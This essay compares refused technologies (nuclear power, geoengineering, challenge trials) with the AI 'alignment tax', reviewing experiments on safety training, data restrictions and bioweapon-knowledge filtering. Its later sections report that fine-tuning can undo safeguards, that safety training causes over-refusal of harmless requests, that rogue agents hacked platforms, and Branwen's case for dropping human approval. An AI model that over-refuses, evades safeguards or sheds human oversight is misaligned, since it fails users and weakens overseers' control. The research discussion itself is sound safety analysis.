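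Scientists have never given up challenge trials outside pandemics. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports that about 30 start each year, or 2% of all infectious-disease trials. Korzekwa counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, while the review cited by Abo and colleagues found 187 studies between 1980 and 2021. Researchers use the method sparingly, but they do use it, so it fits poorly on a list of technologies not pursued.

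### Nuclear power and the harm done by its substitutes

Countries that refused nuclear power generated electricity by burning more coal and gas, and later by building wind and solar plants. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, finds that the main losses were in money, climate and health rather than in electricity supply. It cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution. The estimated benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste was $0.2 billion.

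AI Impacts calculates that generating a fifth of the United States' electricity from cheaply built reactors instead of coal would save $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year. Replacing gas would save almost no money directly and about 2,000 lives a year. American utilities have been moving from coal to gas and wind, so the yearly loss from having few reactors has shrunk. But the earlier deaths can't be undone and much of the carbon dioxide is still in the air, so permanent damage can remain even after a gap in capability closes.

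The refusal may also have stopped nuclear power from becoming cheaper. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, which AI Impacts attributes to stricter and constantly changing safety rules. Korzekwa adds that builders who complete fewer plants learn less about building them cheaply. That fits the theory of learning from use, but construction costs rose in most countries, including some that welcomed nuclear power. South Korea is the exception, with costs about a quarter of American costs. At least one country therefore knows how to build reactors more cheaply, though others might struggle to copy its suppliers and regulations.

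For geoengineering, there is no such country to learn from. The usual proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) reports that scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments have remained rare. Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) reports that a Harvard team put a test flight over Sweden on hold after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people. A British team cancelled another experiment, but its lead scientist cited a conflict of interest over a patent.

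Governments hesitate to use geoengineering because nobody has shown that it is safe, and opponents block the experiments that could test its safety. The estimate of trillions of dollars a year is therefore for a technology that may not work as planned. Some opponents would also reject a safer method, because they object to managing the climate at all.

### Refused, or not good enough?

Maas writes that electric cars were as popular as petrol cars in America in the 1900s, and that they declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader of his essay found this very hard to believe. He objected that batteries could not match a petrol engine until recently, and asked how many of Maas's other cases had similarly dull technical explanations.

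Another reader replied that culture and technology are hard to separate. Electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and did not need a hand crank. If buyers had cared more about pollution, investors might have put more money into batteries, which would have improved sooner. The critic answered that the energy a battery stores per kilogram rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020, and that a long chain of social causes was unlikely to have mattered as much.

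The critic has the stronger argument. Fashion may have influenced some buyers, but electric cars' short range was a serious disadvantage regardless. In any case, nobody refused electric cars on ethical grounds. The objection matters more for weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft, where officials had moral or safety worries as well as technical ones. If engineers could never have made a nuclear aircraft practical, the constraint was not binding and no capability was lost.

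Maas warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an abandoned technology would never have worked, because people would otherwise have pursued it. The remedy is to look for evidence from the time, such as working prototypes, budgets, or competitors who carried on. *Appendix F*, a Cambridge University Press book's note on choosing cases, summarises a similar rule from political science called the "Possibility Principle". Under this rule, a study of why something did not happen should include only cases where it could have happened.

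### What each kind of list leaves out

When a detour succeeds, researchers can test the substitute against the original. If people abandon a route and find no substitute, there may be nothing to measure. For example, nobody can count the patients whom an undiscovered drug would have cured. A collection of famous substitutes will therefore make it look as if little is lost by refusing a technology.

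Lists of restraint have the opposite bias. Their compilers look for technologies that are conspicuously absent, and few people notice the absence of a method that has a good replacement. AI Impacts' list has no entry for the rabbit fever test, for example, although drug makers replaced it for most products without losing anything.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 refusals were detours and 30 caused lasting losses. A historian of successful substitutes finds 40 of the detours and four of the losses, and concludes that 91% of refusals are detours. A compiler of abandoned technologies finds five of the detours and 15 of the losses, and puts the share at 25%. Both recorded the cases they found correctly, and adding more cases would not correct their estimates if they kept searching in the same way.

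A better method is to follow everything that a single rule affected. When the bracero programme ended, tomato growers had a machine and most asparagus growers had nothing comparable, and the researchers counted both. The European cosmetics ban covered tests for skin allergies, which scientists have replaced, and tests for cancer, which they have not. Even this method is biased. Governments are more likely to pass a ban if they expect people to cope with it, so the bans that would have caused the greatest losses may never have become law.

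### Four questions for sorting cases

Until someone compiles an unbiased sample, four questions can help judge a particular refusal. Was a substitute in sight? Did research towards the same end continue? Did everyone refuse? Did the value lie in the route itself, so that no other route could supply it?

| Question | Challenge trials for the first COVID-19 vaccines | Nuclear power | Geoengineering |
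|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute in sight? | Yes, field trials | Yes, coal and gas, later wind and solar | Cutting emissions, which is slower and costs more |
| Research continued? | Yes, at great speed | Yes, on most energy sources | On paper, with very few outdoor tests |
| Everyone refused? | No, Britain went ahead, though late | No, France and others built reactors | No country has deployed it |
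| Value in the route itself? | No | Partly, as steady power with low emissions | Partly, as fast and cheap cooling |
| Likely result | Detour with little or no delay | Detour for electricity, with lasting harm to health and climate | Lasting penalty possible, if the technology works |

The last question can matter more than the others. Field trials were a good substitute for finding out whether a vaccine worked, but researchers could not use them to observe the first hours of an infection. The same refusal was therefore a detour for vaccine makers and a real loss for some immunologists. British scientists later recovered part of that loss because not everyone had refused.

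Whether others continue with a technology matters less when their results cannot easily be used elsewhere. Any laboratory can read a British paper on the immune response, but an American utility cannot buy a South Korean reactor at the South Korean price. If one country went ahead with geoengineering, it would change the climate for everyone, including those who had refused.

The answers to these four questions also depend on when someone asks them. In March 2020 many experts doubted that anyone could test a vaccine within 18 months, and they had good reason to fear that field trials would stall. Someone answering the questions then might have predicted a heavy loss. The questions also come partly from cases whose outcomes are already known. A fair test would be to answer them for a new refusal, such as the American decision to stop funding fetal tissue research, and check the prediction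 some years later.

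## AI models trained with and without a constraint

AI researchers can often observe what would have happened without a constraint, whereas economists who study CFCs or stem cells have to estimate it. Researchers can copy a trained model, train one copy under the constraint, leave the other unchanged and give both the same tests. They can also train two models from scratch on the same text, except that one model's text leaves out what the constraint forbids.

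Further training for any purpose can damage a model, so a fair test of a constraint added this way would give the unconstrained copy just as much training on something harmless. Most experiments use an untouched copy instead, so researchers may attribute to the constraint damage that any careless retraining would have caused. Training both versions from scratch avoids this problem, but it is so expensive that researchers usually train each version only once, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance.

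Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers train it on far fewer examples to answer questions, solve problems step by step or decline dangerous requests. Constraining the pretraining text is much closer to refusing a technical route than constraining post-training is, because it restricts what developers may build the model from, while post-training constraints mostly restrict what the finished model will do.

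### Defining and measuring the alignment tax

The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is what developers give up by making an AI system aligned instead of building an unaligned one. According to LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, the tax can range from zero, where the aligned system is just as good and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one, to a maximum, where alignment makes the system useless. The site credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses, accepting the tax and finding ways to reduce it. The experiments described here are about reducing it. Whether developers will accept the tax that remains depends on their competitors.

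Jan Leike, when he led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the cost into three taxes.

- The performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned version.
- The development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning it, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate its answers.
- The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release.

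Leike's rough guess was that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. He thought a model ten times larger would have needed about the same effort. Aligning GPT-3 took nine months, and OpenAI could later repeat the process in three by reusing data and code. But he warned that more capable models would eventually need new alignment methods, so the time savings might not carry over.

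Leike also proposed a way to express lost performance as extra computing. Suppose an aligned model gives worse answers than an unaligned one, but matches it by making two attempts at every task and keeping the better answer (best-of-2). This doubles the computing, so the tax is 100%. If a share q of tasks needs the best of n attempts and the rest need only one, the tax is q(n − 1). Needing best-of-4 on 10% of tasks is therefore a tax of 0.1 × 3, or 30%. Leike gave 40% for this example because he counted all four attempts as extra, although the unaligned model also needs one.

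Extra computing can make up for lost ability only if somebody can tell which attempt is best and the model still succeeds some of the time. Suppose alignment cuts a model's success rate from 60% to 40%. If the model has a 40% chance on every problem and its attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 64% of the time, so doubling the computing makes up the loss. If the model instead always solves the same 40% of problems and never solves the rest, more attempts won't help.

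### The first measurements

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021. The worry then was that aligned models might be less capable than unaligned ones. OpenAI soon saw this happen with InstructGPT, whose scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. The company recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the later training to preserve what the model had already learned.

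Other developers sometimes found that alignment training improved scores on several tests, meaning the performance tax was negative. So by the end of 2022, the tax looked like a modest problem with a known remedy. It became a serious concern again when developers began training models to reason at length.

### What safety training did to reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, in which every response is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, in which the responses contain long reasoning written by another model.

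| Version of the model | Average on three mathematics and science tests | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal made the model very safe, but the model lost more capability than it had gained from learning to reason. The training took little development effort, only ten minutes on eight processors. Because every example showed a short thought, the model may have learned to stop thinking as well as to refuse.

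The smaller loss from SafeChain is less certain. One of the three tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. On a test of 500 problems, the score fell from 91.6% to 87.4%, a difference of 21 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

For another model, LIMO32B, retraining with SafeChain lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. In this case, at least, the loss of capability came from the retraining itself, not from the model becoming safer.

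### Four ways to reduce the loss

If clumsy training causes much of the damage, better training should prevent it. Researchers tested several remedies in 2026. The table gives percentage scores on ability tests before safety training, after ordinary safety training, and after the new method.

| Method | Model | Test | Before | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradient projection | Qwen2.5-7B | Following precise instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
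| Distribution-grounded data | s1.1-7B | Average of four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Qwen3-0.6B | Average of five reasoning and coding tests | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Qwen3-8B | Same five tests | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| Alignment pretraining | 6.9B model trained from scratch | Average of seven tests | 49 (twin model) | – | 45, or 47 if added late |

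*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the tax as a kind of forgetting. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most improves performance on the current examples. A step that improves safety may also disturb older abilities, and orthogonal gradient projection removes the part of the step that would disturb them. For example, if a model has two parameters, its best step for safety is (3, 4), and its ability to follow instructions depends only on the first parameter, the method takes the step (0, 4), which still improves safety without affecting instruction following.

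A real model has billions of parameters, so the researchers estimate which directions matter from a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers. If g is the best step for safety and u₁, …, uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions to protect, the new step is g − Σ(g·uⱼ)uⱼ. This protects the sampled abilities only approximately and only for small steps, so the researchers have to recalculate the directions every few steps.

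Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on instruction following by 12 points, and projection recovered nearly all of the loss. On a broad test of knowledge, however, the score fell from 73.5 to 72.1 with ordinary training and to 70.6 with projection. For Llama3.1-8B, projection recovered only about 60% of the loss on instruction following. Sun and colleagues summarise their results with an average that mixes improvements in safety with changes in ability, and they rightly tell readers to look at the separate scores. In a one-stage version of the experiment, projection lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so preserving some of the model's ability required more development time. The InstructGPT remedy of mixing in general examples took over four hours.

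Xie and colleagues suspect that the style of the safety examples causes the damage. Other models or people usually write these examples, and a model that learns to imitate unfamiliar prose may lose its own way of reasoning. In distribution-grounded refinement, the model first rewrites each example in its own words. A filter discards rewrites that ramble or comment on the task, and training then continues as usual. With the DirectRefusal examples, this recovered 30 of the 39 points lost, while the average safety score stayed above 96%. With the STAR-1 examples, it recovered only 3 of 17. Unfamiliar style therefore seems to explain much of the damage from DirectRefusal but little of the damage from STAR-1.

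Even self-written examples have a drawback, according to *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary training makes a model imitate every word of a fixed answer, although whether it helps or refuses depends mostly on the first few words, such as "Sure" or "Here". In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own answer to a question. A frozen copy of the model is given the same question plus a hidden instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. At each word of the answer, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy. Where the probabilities already match, almost nothing changes, so most of the correction falls on the opening words.

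The method outperformed training on fixed self-written answers in all five models tested, and two of them ended above their starting scores. But Qwen3-8B's gain came entirely from coding, and its scores on two mathematics tests and one science test fell slightly. An older method also raised one of the coding scores by almost ten points, so the coding gain may come more from better-formatted programs than from better reasoning.

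The average also leaves out refusals of harmless requests, a loss that users would notice even if the model is as good at algebra as before. Before safety training, Qwen3-8B refused 0.5% of a set of such requests. It refused 11% after on-policy self-distillation, compared with 15% after training on fixed answers.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier in training. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and may learn to expect such behaviour from an AI assistant. The researchers trained models from scratch and gave one of them additional documents, about 1% of its training text, in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well. They tested the models on thousands of choices between an acceptable and an unacceptable action. The share of unacceptable choices fell from 45%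 without the additional documents to 9% with them. In situations that the documents did not cover, it fell from 40% to 6%.

Scores were two to four percentage points lower than a twin model's after both had received the same post-training. Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, though a fall from 49 to 45 is about 8% of the original score. Most of the loss came from two tests of elementary science and everyday physical reasoning. Each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time, too much for the team to repeat the runs and measure how much the scores vary by chance. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training halved the loss and kept much of the benefit.

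Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) surveyed research up to the middle of 2025 in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* and found that remedies reduced the safety tax but left a slight loss. The 2026 results mostly fit that description, with smaller losses and a few gains. Researchers found these partial remedies within about a year of the first report on reasoning models, far faster than chemists replaced CFCs. The AI researchers had the advantage of being able to test an idea in hours, on models that anyone can download.

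### Knowledge that a model keeps but does not express

Some of the loss may be reversible because the model still has the ability. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa answer survey questions. Some questions covered harmless topics, such as family life, and others covered sensitive topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Models with full post-training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. The difference, 11.5 points, is the "safety tax".

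The researchers also examined the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer when they refused. These matched the survey results slightly better than the answers the models gave to other sensitive questions, scoring 0.718 against 0.690 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In one family of models, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36% over three stages of post-training, but the answers they did give were no less accurate. When the researchers weakened the internal signal associated with refusal, a model gave the answers it had been withholding.

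Model size did not predict the tax. Among 17 models of known size, the correlation was 0.17, which could easily be chance. A sample this small could miss a moderate relationship, but the tax's rise from stage to stage within a model family is good evidence that the training method matters. GPT-5 had almost no excess refusals and the most accurate answers on sensitive topics, so a capable model does not have to refuse heavily. The study's main weakness is that it used only 29 sensitive questions. When the researchers used a wider set of 222, the difference in average accuracy between withheld and given answers disappeared.

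This capability gap affects users but is easy to close, because nobody has to rediscover anything. A rule that limits a model's training text can create a different kind of gap, in which the model never acquires the ability.

### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Most language models learn from web pages whose owners never gave permission. Some people consider this wrong whatever the benefit, and a developer who agrees can use only text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. *The Common Pile* collects such text from 30 sources, including patents, scientific papers, government documents and computer code. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports two comparisons with unlicensed text.

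In the more carefully controlled comparison, researchers trained small models of identical design, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages, scored highest on most tests. The model trained on openly licensed text scored highest on two tests of academic knowledge but significantly worse on three tests of common sense, including one about everyday physical tasks. Earlier research had linked one of these tests to text about hobbies and sports, tutorials and personal blogs, and people rarely publish blogs under an open licence.

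In the other comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens of openly licensed text. It beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and by a wide margin on coding, but was again behind on common sense. The comparison models dated from 2023 and came from other teams, so the apparent near-absence of a penalty reflects two years of progress in preparing data as well as the effect of the licences. The controlled experiment, which better isolates the effect of the licences, was less favourable.

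The amount of text may be a bigger problem than its quality. The team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train a second model on two trillion tokens, and each repetition teaches a model less. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored higher on most tests. A licence rule that has little effect at one trillion tokens could have a severe effect at 36 trillion, because developers who follow it run out of new text. Nobody has measured how large that effect is, because no openly licensed model has had a comparable training budget.

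### Models that honour website opt-outs

A milder rule lets developers use any web page unless its owner objects. Owners usually object through robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages they may collect. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) coined "data compliance gap" for the difference in performance between models that ignore these objections and models that respect them. They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that blocked AI companies' programs as of January 2025, even if it had allowed them when the pages were collected. This removed 8% of the text.

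They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained without honoring opt-outs averaged 42.5 on ten tests, and the model trained with them honored averaged 42.8. That lead comes from a single test on which the first model scored barely better than guessing. Without that test, the second model trails by 0.3 points, so the gap is close to zero either way. Also removing the sites of 1,158 news publishers from the training data gave an average of 42.6.

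The gap was larger in some subjects. The compliant model was less accurate on facts that appear in tables and lists, and on statements designed to mislead. The loss was clearest in medicine. After 1.6 trillion tokens of compliant training, Fan and colleagues trained the model a little further, with or without the blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of health and science claims. The same addition made little or no difference to a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total. An average across all subjects would obscure the loss in medicine, just as the success of most CFC substitutes can obscure the problem with aircraft fire extinguishers.

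The rule also removed less than it seems to, because other websites had republished many of the blocked articles. Passages matching *The New York Times* were still about three-quarters as common in the compliant text as in the full collection. The gap is therefore small partly because blocked articles remained in the training text, and their publishers may feel that the developer has not really respected their refusal.

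Opt-outs are also most common among the sites that developers value most. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an audit that found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites supplying the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. It also cites a finding that 60% of reputable news sites block at least one AI company's program, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. If these patterns continue, obeying opt-outs will gradually reduce the quality of the available text as well as the amount.

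Some developers have adopted the rule for models that people use. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss family of open models whose developers applied current opt-outs to everything they had collected from 2013 to 2024. This shows that the rule is practical, but only a comparison with an otherwise identical model could measure how much it reduced capability.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Supporters of licence rules and opt-outs object to how AI models are trained, while people who filter out text about biological weapons object to a capability the models could gain. Their filter succeeds if it causes a lasting loss of that capability and no other.

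In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list common in hazardous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter used a small language model to check whether some of these documents were really dangerous. Even with this step, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

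The missing knowledge was also hard to restore through further training. When a model has only learned to withhold what it knows, attackers who have a copy can train it further to undo that safety training, often in a few hundred steps. The filtered models had never learned the forbidden subject, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on it, more than ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

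The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the question. A model with access to a search engine might therefore regain much of what the filter removed. People who object to this capability also need to restrict the information supplied to the model. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

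How much legitimate users lose is less clear, because tests of "unrelated abilities" don't cover closely related ones. A filter that removes any document with two suspicious terms will also remove some ordinary virology, and the researchers say they preferred to remove too much. A vaccine designer might notice a loss that general tests don't detect.

### Small models, narrow tests and a moving baseline

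The constraints on pretraining text have been tested on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and most of the remedies for the safety tax on models with 8 billion or fewer. Leading commercial models are far larger. There is some evidence that larger models lose less capability from safety training. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on fixed answers that the models had written themselves, the model with 0.6 billion parameters lost 7.4 points, the one with 1.7 billion lost 3.6 and the one with 8 billion lost 0.7. But size gives little protection against a bad training method, since the model with 32 billion parameters in the earlier study lost 31 points when trained on DirectRefusal.

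Limits on training text may cause a greater loss in larger models, because larger models need more text and the medical gap appeared only after long training. The experiments on small models could therefore overstate the lasting capability loss from safety training and understate the lasting loss from refusing data.

Test scores are also a poor measure of useful work. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used tests, 29 of which could no longer distinguish well between the best models. Qwen3-8B scored 95.5% on a set of school mathematics problems before safety training and 95.1% afterwards, but scores so close to the maximum reveal little about harder mathematics. *EvalSafetyGap* also cites a review of 445 articles about model tests, only 16% of which used statistical methods to check whether differences could be due to chance. Few of the experiments in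 this section measured whether a model could finish a long project or how often it would frustrate its users.

The size of the tax depends on which model the aligned one is compared with. *SAVeR²* (2026), an attempt to avoid the tax by rewarding answers that a program can check, defines it as the drop in reasoning scores from before safety training. By that definition, Qwen3-8B had no tax, because its scores ended higher than they started. But a developer who cared only about ability could have used the same computing power, and perhaps the same self-distillation technique, to improve the model further. The aligned model should be compared with that stronger model, which nobody trained.

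The comparison model also improves from year to year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment lowers every new model's score by two points and unaligned models gain one point a month. Aligned models then stay two months behind, and a remedy that halves the loss reduces the delay to one month. If progress is twice as fast, the same two-point loss is a delay of only one month. But if the fastest progress comes from text that a developer refuses to use, that developer's progress slows and the delay grows, even though each experiment on a small model shows almost no gap.

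## What a penalty means against rivals and over the long term

How much a delay of a few months matters depends on who else is delayed and how far ahead one looks. A company that falls three months behind its competitors may lose customers for good. A three-month delay in a technology's arrival may make no difference over a thousand years.

### Three months behind

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, double about every 3.6 months. If two developers are level and one stops for three months while its rival keeps to this trend, the rival's models will then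 have a time horizon about 1.8 times as long (2^(3/3.6)).

The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a developer three months behind them would reach about 15 hours. If both progressed at the same rate for another year, they would reach about 272 and 153 hours. The ratio would still be 1.8 and the lag still three months, but the difference between them would have grown from 12 hours to 119.

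A pause of a given length puts a developer further behind when progress is faster. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023, and at 196 days over its whole record. A three-month pause would have given the rival a 1.6-fold advantage at the faster rate, or 1.4-fold at the slower one.

The ratio of 1.8 is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the figures for how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put the ratio between 1.7 and 1.9. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affects both developers equally does not change the ratio. The check could not rule out that METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the trend.

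The same proportional increase in task length can be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models went from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. But above 30 minutes, equal proportional increases were roughly equally hard, so a 1.8-fold advantage probably means much the same at 15 hours as at five.

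By the same arithmetic, a constraint that shortened a model's time horizon by 10% would put its developer just over two weeks behind. Experiments on the alignment tax have measured test scores instead of time horizons, so nobody can yet convert their results into weeks. A longer time horizon also doesn't automatically win customers, since many need help only with tasks that take an hour.

### When AI speeds up AI research

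A lead could become more valuable if developers use their models to build the next ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic. Since October 2025, the capabilities of its models have advanced at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

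Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this acceleration may compound. If it does, and each developer's pace depends only on how good its own models are, the developer that paused follows the same path as its rival, three months later. The lag stays at three months, but the capability gap widens as progress speeds up. If the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, the leader's models can do tasks 3.2 times as long as the other developer's can, up from 1.8 times.

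The lag grows only if the leader gains something the follower cannot get later, such as the best researchers or enough revenue to buy up scarce chips. It shrinks if the follower can learn from the leader's publications, hire its staff or train on its models' answers.

### A delay that everybody shares

If both developers stop for the same three months, neither gains on the other or takes its business, but their customers still wait three months longer for better models.

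The danger then comes from outsiders. Suppose the companies in an agreement are six months ahead of one that refuses to join. At the current pace, their AI systems can do tasks 3.2 times as long as the outsider's can. A three-month pause reduces that advantage to 1.8 times, and a six-month pause eliminates it. The members can therefore pause only for about as long as their lead lasts, unless they can slow the outsider too. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to do this for CFCs, but no comparable treaty exists for AI.

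### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano describes two responses to the alignment tax. People can get developers to accept this penalty, either by persuading them one at a time or by helping them act together. Researchers can also look for a detour that reduces the penalty, either by advancing the kinds of AI that are easiest to align or by finding better ways to align the kinds already in use.

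When one developer accepts a penalty for the sake of safety, everyone benefits, but only that developer bears the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause sets a company back by 10 and makes the world safer by an amount worth 4 to each of five companies. The total benefit is 20, but the company that pauses is 6 worse off overall. If all five pause, each gains 20 and loses less than 10, because no rival overtakes it. Persuading one company to pause alone is therefore much harder than getting all five to agree, provided each believes that the others will keep their word.

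Reducing the penalty requires much less trust, because even a company that cares only about profit will adopt a safeguard that carries no penalty. But someone has to find the safeguard in time, and a company under enough pressure may still skip one that causes a two-week delay. In practice the two responses work together, because more companies will accept a delay of two weeks than one of three months.

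### Constraints that customers want

Some AI researchers think people worry too much about the capability penalty, because constraints are often what make a system valuable. After pretraining alone, a model can produce almost any kind of text, which makes it nearly useless for most work. Training it to follow instructions rules out most of that text, and what remains is far more likely to help. InstructGPT is good evidence for this. It scored worse on some standard tests, yet OpenAI's evaluators preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

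This argument works best for constraints that protect the customer. A company will pay extra for an agent that never deletes its files, but it has less reason to pay for one that refuses to help strangers make a biological weapon. Such constraints protect third parties, so the market is unlikely to supply enough of them.

The same researchers argue that some dangerous abilities have no commercial value. Nobody would pay for an AI that plans billions of years ahead, so forbidding such planning would cost nothing. That is true of billions of years, but developers compete on how well their AIs plan over hours, weeks and months, where every extension of the planning range is worth money. A limit strict enough to make a difference would probably forbid something customers want.

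They also expected the market to become a slow-moving oligopoly of a few cautious companies, in which a small penalty would not ruin anyone. So far this has not happened. AI time horizons are doubling faster than before, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) attributes some of the leaps in AI to competition between developers. Governments could still impose the penalty on all developers, as they do with safety rules in other industries.

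### Tools and agents

One of the most ambitious constraints would be to build only "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave all action to people. A navigation app that suggests a route is a tool, while a self-driving car is an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he began in 2016, that tools will lose to agents for two reasons.

His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If a person's approval takes a share h of the original time and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. When approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. When approval takes a tenth of the time, making the rest 10 times faster makes the whole process 5.3 times faster, and making the rest 100 times faster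 makes the whole process only 9.2 times faster. So the faster the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person.

People working with computers may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

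He also argues that acting makes an AI better at knowing things. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and what experiment to run next. Since it can also refrain from acting, and is then a tool, the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This is the list argument again, and it has the same limitation of assuming that the agent has learned when to hold back.

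Events have largely confirmed the economic argument. In September 2023, large language models were essentially chat interfaces (Anthropic, 2026). They now browse the web, run code and take many steps without help. The evidence for the other argument is more mixed. Models still acquire much of their ability in pretraining, when they predict a fixed collection of text and take no actions, and some computer scientists expect pretraining to remain the main source of intelligence.

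Agents have also caused harm that tools could not. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that swarms of rogue agents have hacked online platforms, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Branwen expected that fear and regulation might slow the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to use them would never go away.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is betting that people can get most of the benefits of AI without agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. Neither part would have goals of its own. Researchers could use the system to study diseases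 or work out how to build more powerful AI safely.

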